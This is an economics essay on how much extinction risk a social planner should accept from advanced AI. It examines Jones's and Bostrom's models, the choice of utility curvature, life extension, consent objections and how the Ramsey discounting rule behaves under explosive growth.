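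A fourth estimate of γ comes from how the VSL changes as people get richer. In the standard utility function, a 1% rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a life-year by γ + 1/v percent. With v at 6, that is 1.17% under log utility and 2.17% with γ = 2. Jones (2011) pointed out in *Life and Growth* that the value of life may rise faster than consumption under standard preferences, which leads a richer society to put safety ahead of growth. DOT raises its VSL in proportion to income. If the VSL were exactly proportional to income, γ would be about 0.83, and utility would have no upper bound.

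Surveys measure curvature more directly. Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, gave people hypothetical choices and found median values from 0.6 to 13.2, depending on what the choice was about. Curvature was highest for questions about altruism, followed by risk, inequality between families, and spending now or later. People answered consistently when asked about the same subject in different ways, with correlations above 0.8, but the correlation between their answers on risk and inequality was only about 0.3.

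A decision about AI involves several of these purposes at once, because the planner takes a risk on behalf of other people for a reward that comes later and may go mostly to the rich. The standard function uses a single γ for all of them, so no single survey answer settles which γ to use.

Even a γ measured from choices about risk may not show how fast extra consumption loses its value. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) argue that diminishing marginal utility is only one reason people avoid gambles, and that a separate attitude to risk itself also matters. Someone might refuse a bet even though the prize would do them a great deal of good, and a γ estimated from such choices would make future wealth look less valuable than it is. The planner might still refuse to deploy, because a dislike of risk also applies to gambling with extinction.

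In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) puts measured γ at around 1.5 but cites no source. At that value, the cutoff is 10% for 10% growth and 17% for infinite consumption. *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* (2025) argues for a range of 0.75 to 1.15, because values outside it imply choices that hardly anyone would make at realistic levels of wealth. At 1.15, the cutoff for 10% growth is 22%. At 0.8 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for 10% growth, because future utility would grow at least as fast as the planner discounts it. That result also depends on 10% growth continuing forever, which would multiply consumption by 22,000 in the first century.

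### From small gambles to fifty times today's income

Small gambles are a poor guide to γ. Someone with $1 million of lifetime wealth might, like many people, turn down a coin flip that would win them $110 or lose them $100. If diminishing marginal utility were the only reason, their γ would have to be about 900. They would then also turn down a coin flip that could lose them $800, however large the prize for winning.

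Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, concluded that diminishing marginal utility is not a plausible reason for avoiding risks of $10, $100, $1,000 or even more. People may avoid these risks because they hate losing. He does think diminishing marginal utility explains much of the aversion to large risks, such as uncertainty about lifetime wealth. Choices about careers and retirement savings should therefore be better evidence about γ than small bets.

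Even those choices involve incomes that people have today. Fifty times average US consumption is about $2 million a year, and very few people spend that much. The standard function uses the same γ at $2 million as at $40,000, but nobody has tested whether this is right for a whole society.

The assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a planner's γ is 2 up to twice today's consumption and 1 above that. Anyone who watched this planner choose among ordinary incomes would conclude that γ was 2. But this planner's utility has no upper limit, and at 50 times today's consumption it is 8.1, compared with 6.98 for a planner whose γ is 2 throughout. To get an immediate 50-fold rise in consumption instead of no growth, the first planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 26% and the second up to 14%.

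The function gives implausible answers for low incomes. With γ = 2 and Jones's ū of 7, utility falls to zero at one-seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. With γ = 3, it falls to zero at about $11,100. Taken literally, the function implies that anyone living on less would be better off dead, but billions of people live on less than $5,700 a year, and few of them would agree. If a constant γ of 2 or 3 is wrong for people much poorer than Americans, it could also be wrong for people much richer.

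### New products and the utility ceiling

Economic growth brings new products as well as more of the old ones. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only product is horses. Its economists would find that utility levels off as people get more horses, and might conclude that utility has a ceiling. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. On this view, the utility from each product has a ceiling, but new products raise the total utility people can reach.

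Trammell builds this into a utility function with two inputs, consumption and the range of products. If n is the range relative to today's, his function with γ = 2 can take the form

u(c, n) = 7n − n²/c

When n is 1, this is the same as Jones's function, with a ceiling of 7. Doubling consumption alone raises utility from 6 to 6.5. Doubling both consumption and the range of products raises it to 12, because the ceiling rises to 14. Only products that differ enough from existing ones count towards n. For example, a loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't count, because two ordinary loaves provide the same thing.

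New products also help explain why people act as if γ were high when they avoid risky investments but low when they save for a richer future. Suppose γ is 2, consumption grows by 2% a year and the range of products grows by 1%. Consumption of each product then grows by only 1% a year, and an extra dollar loses value no faster than it would under log utility with a fixed range of products. People would therefore be cautious about gambles but still willing to save. Trammell doesn't claim this is the main explanation.

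The important question for a decision about AI is whether it would speed up the arrival of new products, since ordinary growth brings them too. Suppose the range of products grows by 1% a year without AI. If AI raises consumption growth to 10% but leaves the range growing at 1%, the cutoff with γ = 2 is 5.8%, only slightly above the 4.9% for a fixed range. If AI also raises the range's growth to 1.5%, the cutoff rises to 53%. These growth rates are invented and would have to last forever, but they show that a small permanent increase in how fast new products arrive can matter more than a large rise in the output of existing goods.

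Growth figures may not show which kind of change is happening. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) describes an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Someone then invents string quartets, whose quantity grows by 1% a year. People have as much food as before and music as well, yet measured growth falls, eventually to 1%, as more of their spending goes to music. So even if we assume that AI will bring 10% growth, we don't know how much better off it would make people.

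Historical estimates of the benefit from new products vary widely. Greenwood and Uysal (2005), in *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy*, concluded that US welfare grew by at least 1.5% a year between 1800 and 2000, and perhaps by as much as 10%. Jones has since taken up the question himself. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, estimate the growth of utility without assuming any particular γ. The VSL is the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the utility of one more dollar. If people save sensibly, the utility of a dollar falls each year by the interest rate minus ρ. Together these give

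growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + ρ − interest rate

If the VSL grows by 5% a year, ρ is 1% and the interest rate is 4%, lifetime utility grows by 2% a year. For the United States, Trammell and Jones find that lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while the usual calculation from consumption gives only about a doubling. If that is right, it is hard to believe that utility has a ceiling just above today's level. But if the correct interest rate is four percentage points higher than the Treasury bill rate they used, the same method implies that lifetime utility has fallen by more than half, which is also hard to believe. The estimate is weak evidence because it depends so heavily on the choice of interest rate.

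Some of the most valuable new products are medicines. Trammell and Jones give the example of Nathan Rothschild, who died of an infection in 1836 despite his enormous wealth. An antibiotic would have been worth more to him than anything he could buy, mostly because it would have kept him alive. A planner who counts longer lives separately would count that benefit twice by also including it as a higher ceiling on the utility of each year.

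A person can also enjoy only so many products. Trammell's function adds up the utility of every product, but someone who spends an evening at a string quartet can't spend it on something else. If new products mostly replace old ones in a day of fixed length, the ceiling rises more slowly than n and may eventually stop rising. Still, a ceiling makes the planner cautious only if it is close to what people already have. If AI immediately raised everyone to a ceiling of 14 instead of 7, and ordinary growth could never get past 7, the cutoff would be 54% instead of 7.1%.

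## Longer lives as a benefit of AI

A ceiling on utility applies to each year of life, so it doesn't limit the gain from living more years. With γ = 2, a year at today's consumption has a utility of 6, and more wealth can't raise that above 7. An extra year of life at today's consumption adds another 6. If AI lengthens lives as well as making people richer, even a planner with a high γ has a lot to gain from it.

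Jones describes longer lives as "in the same units" as existential risk. Extinction and medicine both change how many years people live, so the planner can compare their effects without knowing what an extra dollar is worth. If AI brings an extinction hazard of 0.5% a year but also lowers the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5%, each person is as likely to survive the year as before, and any growth in consumption is a pure gain.

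### Halving the death rate

Jones reasons that an AI able to raise growth to 10% might also cure cancer and heart disease, so in one version of his second model, where the whole extinction risk comes at once, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The planner's 2% discount rate in that model is the 1% death rate plus another 1%, which is pure time preference minus the birth rate. If every year had the same utility, the whole future would be worth 1/0.02 = 50 times one year, or 1/0.015 = 66.7 times one year with the lower death rate. The planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 50/66.7 = 25%, whatever the utility of a year of life, because it cancels out.

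Growth adds a little to this. With γ = 2, 10% growth and the lower death rate, the discounted utility of a future with AI is

U = 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458

Without AI it is 325, as before, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458 = 29.0%.

| γ | 10% growth only | Halved death rate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

Jones reports the first and last columns, and the middle one follows from his formula if growth stays at 2%. Curvature (γ) greatly affects how much risk is worth taking for growth but barely affects how much is worth taking for longer lives. With γ = 3, halving the death rate justifies about 13 times as much risk as raising growth to 10%.

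These cutoffs don't require the planner to care about people not yet born. A selfish person with a pure time preference of 1% and the same death rates would get the same cutoffs, because the chance of dying reduces the weight of later years just as discounting does.

A more extreme result does depend on future people. Jones lowers the discount rate so far that the planner marks down the future by only 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with the lower death rate. The future with AI is then worth about eleven times as much, and with γ = 2 and infinite consumption the cutoff rises to 91%. If AI doesn't change the death rate, the same low discount rate reduces the cutoff to 3.1%. The 91% comes partly from Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays the same while the death rate halves, which makes the population grow faster forever. He also gives an example with a fixed number of births each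 year and no discounting, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers a much larger gain. He takes the person-affecting view and asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise the life expectancy of those alive today. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine.

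His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. A launch with extinction risk δ therefore raises life expectancy if

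(1 − δ) × 1,400 > 40, which gives δ < 97%

The general condition allows for better lives as well as longer ones. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Life expectancy at a constant death rate m is 1/m, so launching is better if

δ < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the cutoff rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. Quality changes the cutoff more when AI adds fewer years. If AI adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the cutoff is 33.3% at equal quality, 66.7% if life is twice as good and 93.3% if it is ten times as good.

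### When later years count for less

The 97% cutoff holds only if the year 3000 matters as much to someone alive today as next year does. If people instead discount later years at 3%, the 40 remaining years are worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03) = 18.2 years today, and the 1,400 years are worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03) = 32.6. The cutoff then falls to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%, because most of the extra centuries come too late to count for much.

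People may also value an extra year less when they already have many. Bostrom cites health economists who find that the value of a life of n years rises roughly in proportion to n raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, and he uses 0.74. A life 35 times as long is then worth about 14 times as much, and the cutoff without discounting is 1 − 1/35^0.74, or 93%.

| How later years count | 1,400 years with AI | 60 years with AI |
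|---|---|---|
| All equally | 97% | 33% |
| Discounted at 1% | 69% | 24% |
| Discounted at 3% | 44% | 15% |
| Diminishing returns (power of 0.74) | 93% | 26% |
| Discounted at 3%, with diminishing returns | 35% | 11% |

The curvature in this calculation, 1 − 0.74 = 0.26, measures how fast extra years of life lose their value. Bostrom calls it γ, but in the standard utility function γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value within a year. The same person can have a γ of 2 for consumption and a curvature of 0.26 for years. Jones adds up the discounted years, so his curvature over life-years is zero whichever γ he uses for consumption.

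Swapping the two numbers gives absurd results. With a curvature of 2 over life-years, immediate death would have a utility of minus infinity, so a person would not accept even a one-in-a-billion risk of it, whatever the gain. With a γ of 0.26 for consumption, someone whose consumption doubled would still value an extra dollar five-sixths as much as before.

Even 0.26 may be too low for a gamble like this. It implies that people would accept a 40% chance of dying immediately to double the years they have left. Bostrom himself thinks that few people would take such a bet at 50%, even with a small bonus. If someone would accept at most a 10% risk of death for a doubling, and their curvature is the same at every length of life, their cutoff for 1,400 years is 42%, before any discounting. Nobody has ever had to choose between a life of 400 years and one of 1,400, so the true curvature at those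 lengths is unknown.

Bostrom rejects the more radical view, which he calls the "full cup" view, that a life is complete at around 70 and further years add little. He argues that extra years seem unattractive now because old age brings illness, pain and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues, in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people want to go on living at 80, even when they are ill, but much weaker evidence about whether they would risk their next ten years for a chance to live into their tenth century.

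### How likely and how soon

Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would immediately deliver the 1,400-year life expectancy, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. Without discounting, the probability hardly matters. If AI has only a 10% chance of extending lives to 1,400 years and otherwise adds nothing, life expectancy after a safe launch is still 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the cutoff is 77%. With a 3% discount rate, the same 10% chance gives a cutoff of only 7%. Someone who discounts the future therefore needs good evidence that radical life extension would work, even though a small chance of it could persuade someone who doesn't discount.

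A delay in the arrival of new treatments has a similar effect. The treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. If they arrive 20 years after the launch and death rates stay the same until then, 39% of the people who survive the launch will die before they can benefit. With a 3% discount rate, the cutoff falls from 44% to 21%, but without discounting it is still 95%.

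A failed launch could also leave people alive but miserable. An online commenter on Bostrom's paper worried that powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The medicine that lengthens good lives could also lengthen bad ones. If failure meant living 1,400 years, each as bad as an ordinary year is good, the cutoff without discounting would fall from 97% to 49%.

### Other ways to live longer

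Only the years of life that people would not have gained without AI count as a benefit of it. Jones points out that researchers already use AI to predict how proteins fold and to discover drugs, and a pause in frontier training need not stop them. Let q be the probability that ordinary medicine or narrower AI would deliver the same lifespan just as soon. This multiplies every cutoff for Bostrom's launch by 1 − q. At q = 50%, the 97% cutoff falls to 49%, and the 44% cutoff with a 3% discount rate falls to 22%.

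In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic complained that Bostrom gave no probability for a longevity breakthrough without superintelligence and treated the possibility only as a check on his results. Replying to another commenter, who had raised cryonics, Bostrom wrote that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He accepts that a breakthrough would weaken the case for haste. In his paper's example, if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could then wait 50 years for safer AI at a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries now.

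Several commenters proposed an alternative, cryonics, which means freezing people who have just died in the hope that future doctors can revive them. A person who would accept a 97% chance of death for a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life should find cryonics attractive even if it will probably fail, and it endangers nobody else. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current preservation methods are good enough, but notes that hardly anyone signs up. This may be because people want extra centuries less than his calculation assumes, although he attributes it to social obstacles and the prospect of waking up cut off from the life they knew.

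### Would it be acceptable to kill 97%?

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the extinction risk to be read as the expected share of people who die. This suggests testing the argument on a treatment that would give 3% of the world's population another 1,400 years of life but kill the other 97%. Of 8 billion people, 240 million would survive and live another 336 billion years in total. Without the treatment, all 8 billion would live another 40 years each on average, or 320 billion in total. If only life-years count, we should administer the treatment and kill 7.76 billion people, which almost everyone would call monstrous.

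A defender of the calculation could reply that the treatment sacrifices most people to benefit a few, whereas everyone wins or loses together when superintelligence is launched. But if a lottery picked the survivors of the treatment, each person would have the same 3% chance of surviving in both cases, and their life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Anyone who still objects to the treatment must think that something besides expected life-years matters, such as a right not to be killed. It is hard to see why that right would stop applying when everyone is in danger at once. The launch even seems worse than the lottery, because extinction would leave no survivors to carry on what the dead cared about.

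The test shows that a gain in average life expectancy isn't enough to justify a launch. It doesn't show that every risk is unacceptable. People accept some danger from traffic and power stations in return for benefits they share.

### What people want, and who decides

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström admits that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint in the online discussion that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it. That is true, but an average life expectancy doesn't show whether a majority would agree. With a 3% discount rate and constant death rates, a person with ten years left would accept a 76% risk for the chance of 1,400 years, while a person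 with 70 years left would accept only 31%. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch.

Häggström also doubts that people want what the calculation assumes. He predicts that the average person, if asked, would accept less than a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in order to live to 1,000, though he has no survey to support this. Jan Kulveit argued in the online discussion that a count of life-years leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy, for the world to continue, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom says that concern for the young and concern for the old may roughly cancel, since people love their parents as well as their children. Another commenter noted that many people, religious and otherwise, find the prospect of biological immortality repellent. If they are right about their own lives,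 and a year in that world would be half as good for them as a year now, the 1,400 years would be worth 16.3 of today's years at a 3% discount rate. That is less than the 18.2 they already expect, so no extinction risk would be worth taking.

Häggström and Kulveit both suspect that Bostrom's paper will lead readers to believe that AI should go faster, while leaving him free to answer objections by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. The paper does state that its models imply no particular policy on their own, because nobody fully controls when AI arrives and an attempt to change the timing could backfire. In the online discussion, Bostrom added that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, only as one component of a more plausible view. But critics can fairly point out that the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without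 repeating that condition.

The 97% figure also isn't enough to decide whether to pause, because it comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all. Someone who would accept a 90% risk rather than never launch should still wait a year if waiting would lower the risk to 80%. Their chance of surviving the launch would double, while their chance of dying of something else during that year is about 2.5%. Bostrom therefore also models when to launch.

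## The Ramsey rule when consumption grows explosively

A pause delays the benefits of AI, so its cost depends on how much later benefits are worth today. Economists discount later consumption with the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + γg, which they have mostly applied to economies that grow by 1% or 2% a year. At the growth rates Jones considers for AI, the rule gives discount rates above 20%. Consumption lost a few decades from now then counts for almost nothing, but this isn't true of lost years of life.

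### Deriving the rule

Suppose a planner can take a small amount ε from a person's consumption today and give back one unit in t years. Taking ε costs ε × u′(c₀) in utility, where c₀ is consumption today. Giving back one unit adds u′(c_t), which the planner multiplies by e^(−ρt) because it comes later. The planner is indifferent when

ε × u′(c₀) = e^(−ρt) × u′(c_t)

Since marginal utility is c^(−γ), steady growth in consumption at a rate g multiplies it by e^(−γgt) over t years, so

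ε = e^(−ρt) × e^(−γgt) = e^(−(ρ + γg)t)

One unit of consumption in t years is therefore worth e^(−rt) units today, where r = ρ + γg. The first term, ρ, is impatience. The second term, γg, reflects the lower value of an extra dollar to richer people, and it remains even if the planner cares about all dates equally.

If ρ = 1% and γ = 2, r is 5% when consumption grows by 2% a year, 21% at 10% growth and 61% at 30% growth. The table shows what $100 in ten years is worth today at each rate.

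| Growth | Consumption in ten years (today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | $74 | $61 | $50 |
| 10% | 2.7 | $33 | $12 | $4.50 |
| 30% | 20 | $4.50 | $0.22 | $0.01 |

Impatience alone would reduce the $100 only to $90. The rest of the fall comes from growth, so two planners with the same ethical views can differ by a factor of almost 300 in how they value the same $100 if one expects 30% growth and the other expects 2%.

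The rule doesn't require steady growth. Only the ratio of future to present consumption matters, so g is the average growth rate between now and the date in question. If growth stays at 2% for five years and then jumps to 10%, the average over ten years is 6%, r is 13%, and the $100 is worth $27 today.

Growth of 10% or 30% is far above what some forecasts expect in the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. With γ = 2, that would raise r by less than one percentage point.

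### What a pause costs in consumption

Suppose AI would immediately raise growth from 2% to 10%, and a pause postpones the change by one year. After the pause, people consume 7.7% less each year than they would have without it. With consumption of $40,000 today, the loss is about $8,400 in year 10 and $62,000 in year 30. At a discount rate of 21%, these losses are worth about $1,020 and $113 today. The loss grows every year in dollars, but its present value shrinks because the people who bear it keep getting richer.

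A planner who kept using the 5% discount rate that suits 2% growth would value the same losses at about $5,100 and $13,800. Each later year would add more than the one before, so the total would be infinite. By this calculation, no reduction in extinction risk could justify even a one-day pause. The mistake is to assume explosive growth when measuring the loss but ordinary growth when discounting it.

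With consistent assumptions and γ = 2, the total utility people lose from the one-year delay is worth 0.72 years of today's consumption, or about $29,000 per person. It is worth 0.37 years with γ = 3 and 8 years with log utility. The log figure is much larger because losing 7.7% of consumption reduces log utility by the same amount however rich people are.

These figures assume that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the gains went mainly to people who own AI companies, average consumption could grow by 10% a year while many workers' consumption didn't grow at all. The planner should discount a dollar for one of those workers at only 1% a year, so $100 in ten years would be worth $90 today. That is seven times what it would be worth if it went to someone whose consumption grows by 10% a year. Delay therefore does more harm if AI's gains would have reached people who otherwise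 stay poor.

### Why life-years keep their value

A year of life in t years has a utility of u(c_t). Discounting it for time and dividing by today's marginal utility gives its value in today's money:

e^(−ρt) × u(c_t)/u′(c₀)

The growth rate affects this value only through u(c_t), which with γ = 2 can rise from 6 to at most 7. The Ramsey rule gives the same answer if we apply it to the right price. At the time, people would value the life-year at u(c_t)/u′(c_t). Multiplying by the Ramsey discount factor gives

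[u(c_t)/u′(c_t)] × [e^(−ρt) × u′(c_t)/u′(c₀)] = e^(−ρt) × u(c_t)/u′(c₀)

The two u′(c_t) terms cancel. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less, so they would give up more dollars for another year of life. This rising price offsets the γg term in the discount rate, so the discount rate for life-years is roughly ρ.

Discounting today's price of life at the Ramsey rate is a mistake. The table shows how large the error becomes with γ = 2 and 10% growth, starting from six years of consumption at $40,000.

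| Years from now | Price of a life-year at the time | Correct value today | Today's price discounted at 21% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $240,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| 10 | $2.0 million | $240,000 | $29,000 |
| 30 | $112 million | $206,000 | $440 |
| 50 | $6.2 billion | $170,000 | $7 |

Average consumption would be almost $6 million a year by the time a year of life is priced at $6.2 billion, which makes that price less absurd than it looks. The price also depends on γ staying at 2 at such incomes. The correct value today is much less sensitive to this assumption, because calculating it requires only the utility of a future year of life and the marginal utility of a dollar now.

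The correct value hardly changes in the first ten years because life also gets better. The exact discount rate for a life-year is ρ − g/v, where g is consumption growth and v is the value of a life-year as a multiple of consumption. If v starts at 6 and g is 10%, the rate starts at −0.7%, so a year of life in the near future is worth slightly more than one today. As people get richer, v rises and the rate approaches ρ, which is 1%.

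Jones accounts for this in his total utility for a future with AI, which for γ = 2 is 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + g). The growth rate g appears only in the second term, the shortfall from the utility ceiling, so growth does not discount the ceiling.

Raising the price of life in proportion to income, as DOT does, corrects only part of the error. The life-year in year 10 would then be worth $80,000 today instead of $240,000.

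The error is large when we value a whole future. With ρ at 1%, each person's place in a society that grows by 10% a year forever has a present value of 691 years of today's consumption. If we instead hold the price of a life-year at today's level and discount at 21%, the total is 29 years, which understates the loss from extinction by a factor of 24. The same error would also leave out most of the harm from a pause that delays medical treatments, because people who would have lived longer with those treatments also lose years of life.

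### When the pause changes the growth path

The Ramsey rule gives the price of one more dollar on a fixed growth path, but a pause changes the path. If the pause makes people much poorer than they would have been, each further dollar they lose matters more than the last, so no single set of prices is right for the whole loss.

To see how much this matters, we calculate the loss in three ways, again with γ = 2, ρ = 1% and a jump in growth from 2% to 10%. The first uses Ramsey prices from the path without a pause. The second, which is the correct method, takes the difference in total utility between the two paths. The third uses Ramsey prices from the path with a pause. All results are in years of today's consumption.

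| Length of pause | Prices without the pause | Difference in total utility | Prices with the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 10 years | 3.3 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Forever | 3.8 | 24 | infinite |

For a one-year pause, the Ramsey rule is wrong by about 8% in either direction, which is small compared with the uncertainty about γ. For a ten-year pause, it gives half or twice the true loss. For a permanent ban, it misses most of the loss if it uses prices from the fast path, and gives an infinite loss if it uses prices from the slow path. A planner comparing long pauses therefore has to calculate total utility on each path, which is how Jones finds his risk cutoffs.

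Total utility can also be used to evaluate extinction that comes later. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculated how late certain extinction would have to come for a planner to accept it in exchange for faster growth. With 30% growth, ρ at 3% and log utility, the planner would accept extinction if it came at least 42 years after AI took over the economy. With γ = 1.5, the minimum rises to 196 years. Both results follow from giving little weight to distant lives, since at 3% a life-year 196 years away counts for less than 0.3% of one today.

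Their results for immediate extinction are much more cautious than Jones's. With γ = 1.5 and the same growth and discount rates, they find a cutoff of 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their table gives 0.0028 as a probability.) The cutoff is low mainly because of how they value being alive. Their numbers fit a calculation in which today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has zero utility. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones. If the value is 6 instead, the same calculation gives a cutoff of about 16%.

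### When total utility is infinite

Comparing totals works only if they are finite. With γ below 1, utility has no ceiling and eventually grows at a rate of (1 − γ)g. If the planner discounts it more slowly than that, each year adds more to the total than the year before. The total is finite only if

ρ > (1 − γ)g

This is the same as requiring r to exceed g, which also makes the present value of future consumption finite. If γ is at least 1, any positive ρ is enough.

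At γ = 0.7, ρ must exceed 0.6% to keep the total finite when growth is 2%, 3% when growth is 10%, and 9% when growth is 30%. A discount rate high enough for ordinary growth can therefore be too low for explosive growth. In Growiec and Prettner's results for γ = 0.7 and ρ at 5%, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 22% when AI brings 5% growth and 56% when it brings 10%. At 20% growth, the total with AI becomes infinite, and the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. If ρ is only 0.2%, the total is infinite even without AI, so the two totals can't be meaningfully compared.

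An infinite total is a reason to distrust the assumption that growth lasts forever. Suppose γ is 0.7, ρ is 1% and a life-year today is worth six years of consumption. Suppose also that AI raises growth from 2% to 10%, and that growth eventually stops with or without AI. The cutoff is 53% if growth stops after 50 years, 80% if it stops after 100 years and 97% if it stops after 200 years. After 200 years, people with AI would consume almost 500 million times as much as today. The decision about AI now would depend on whether consumption can rise that far and still keep improving people's lives.

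### Uncertainty about growth

Nobody knows how fast consumption will grow, and this uncertainty usually lowers the discount rate. Suppose someone will consume either 0.5 or 1.5 units, with equal odds, instead of 1 for certain. With γ = 2, a little extra consumption is worth 4 times as much to them at 0.5 units as at 1, and 0.44 times as much at 1.5. The average is 2.2, so the uncertainty more than doubles the value of extra consumption.

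If growth varies randomly around an average ḡ, independently from year to year, with a standard deviation of σ, the rule becomes

r = ρ + γḡ − ½γ²σ²

The last term is the precautionary effect. Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2014), in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?*, illustrate its size with US data from 1889 to 1978, when consumption grew by 1.8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 3.6%. With γ = 2 and no pure time preference, the effect lowers r only from 3.6% to 3.34%. If AI raised the standard deviation to 10%, the effect would lower r by two percentage points.

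Gollier argues in *On the Underestimation of the Precautionary Effect in Discounting* that one country's history understates the uncertainty about consumption growth. He uses data on 190 countries from 1969 to 2010 to justify a much lower discount rate.

The effect could be large for AI. In a working paper on AI and growth, Wachter and Wachter consider a future in which growth averages about 7% but is very uncertain. They replace the single γ with two numbers, 3 for attitudes to risk and 1 for attitudes to consuming now or later. If growth without AI were 2%, the extra growth alone would raise the interest rate on safe investments by about five percentage points. In their model, the rate rises by only about half a point.

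Year-to-year shocks lower r by the same amount at every horizon. Uncertainty about the growth rate itself has an effect that increases with time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that growth is 10% forever and a 90% chance that it is 2% forever, with ρ at 1% and γ = 2. The discount rate is then either 21% or 5%, and the average of the two is 6.6%. But the value today of a sure dollar in t years is the average of the discount factors:

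0.1 × e^(−0.21t) + 0.9 × e^(−0.05t)

| Years from now | $100 if growth is 10% | $100 if growth is 2% | Average of the two values | Rate that gives this average | $100 discounted at 6.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $81 | $95 | $94 | 6.5% | $94 |
| 10 | $12 | $61 | $56 | 5.8% | $52 |
| 30 | $0.18 | $22 | $20 | 5.3% | $14 |
| 100 | almost nothing | $0.67 | $0.61 | 5.1% | $0.14 |

After 30 years, a dollar in the fast-growth future is worth so little that nearly all the average value comes from the slow-growth future, whose discount rate therefore largely determines the overall rate. Weitzman (1998) proved in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that the overall rate always falls towards the lowest rate that has any chance of being right. Arrow and colleagues give an example with less extreme growth. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 3%, with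 γ = 2 and no pure time preference, the rate falls from 3.8% to 2% over 300 years.

This falling rate does not apply to the consumption that a pause gives up, because Weitzman assumes an investment that is small compared with the world economy and pays the same in good and bad futures. A frontier AI system is not small, and it produces most of its extra consumption in the futures where growth is fast and people need the extra least.

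Suppose AI would give someone an extra $100 in year 10, but only in the future with 10% growth. That future has a 10% chance of happening, and $100 there is worth $12.25 today, so the expected value is $1.22. If we instead multiplied the average gain of $10 by the average discount factor, we would get $5.58, more than four times the correct value.

The remedy is to discount within each possible future and then average the results. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) does this for climate damage, following a method the EPA used in 2023. The discount rate in each simulated future depends on how fast consumption grows there. With ρ at 0.2% and γ at 1.24, the values that match a near-term rate of 2%, a future with 10% growth would have a discount rate of 12.6%.

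Uncertain growth matters much less for years of life. With γ = 2, a life-year in year 30 has a utility of 6.45 if growth is 2% and 6.95 if it is 10%, and the planner discounts both at ρ.

### Extinction as a reason to discount

A benefit in the future is worth nothing if nobody is alive to receive it. Multiplying the earlier discount factor by the chance of surviving an extinction hazard h for t years, e^(−ht), gives

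r = ρ + h + γg

An extinction hazard of 1% a year raises the discount rate for consumption from 21% to 22% when growth is 10%, which makes little difference. For life-years, the rate rises from about 1% to 2%, which roughly halves the value of the future. Economists who reject discounting future people's well-being often still discount for the risk of extinction. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate policy, which Arrow and colleagues cite, assumed a hazard of 0.1% a year.

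The possibility of a disaster that leaves survivors lowers the discount rate, because the survivors would be poorer and an extra dollar would do more for them. Arrow and colleagues report an estimate that, with γ = 2, the possibility of depressions, pandemics and similar catastrophes could reduce r by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points. The effect of AI risk on the discount rate therefore depends on whether a disaster would kill everyone or leave people alive in a ruined economy.

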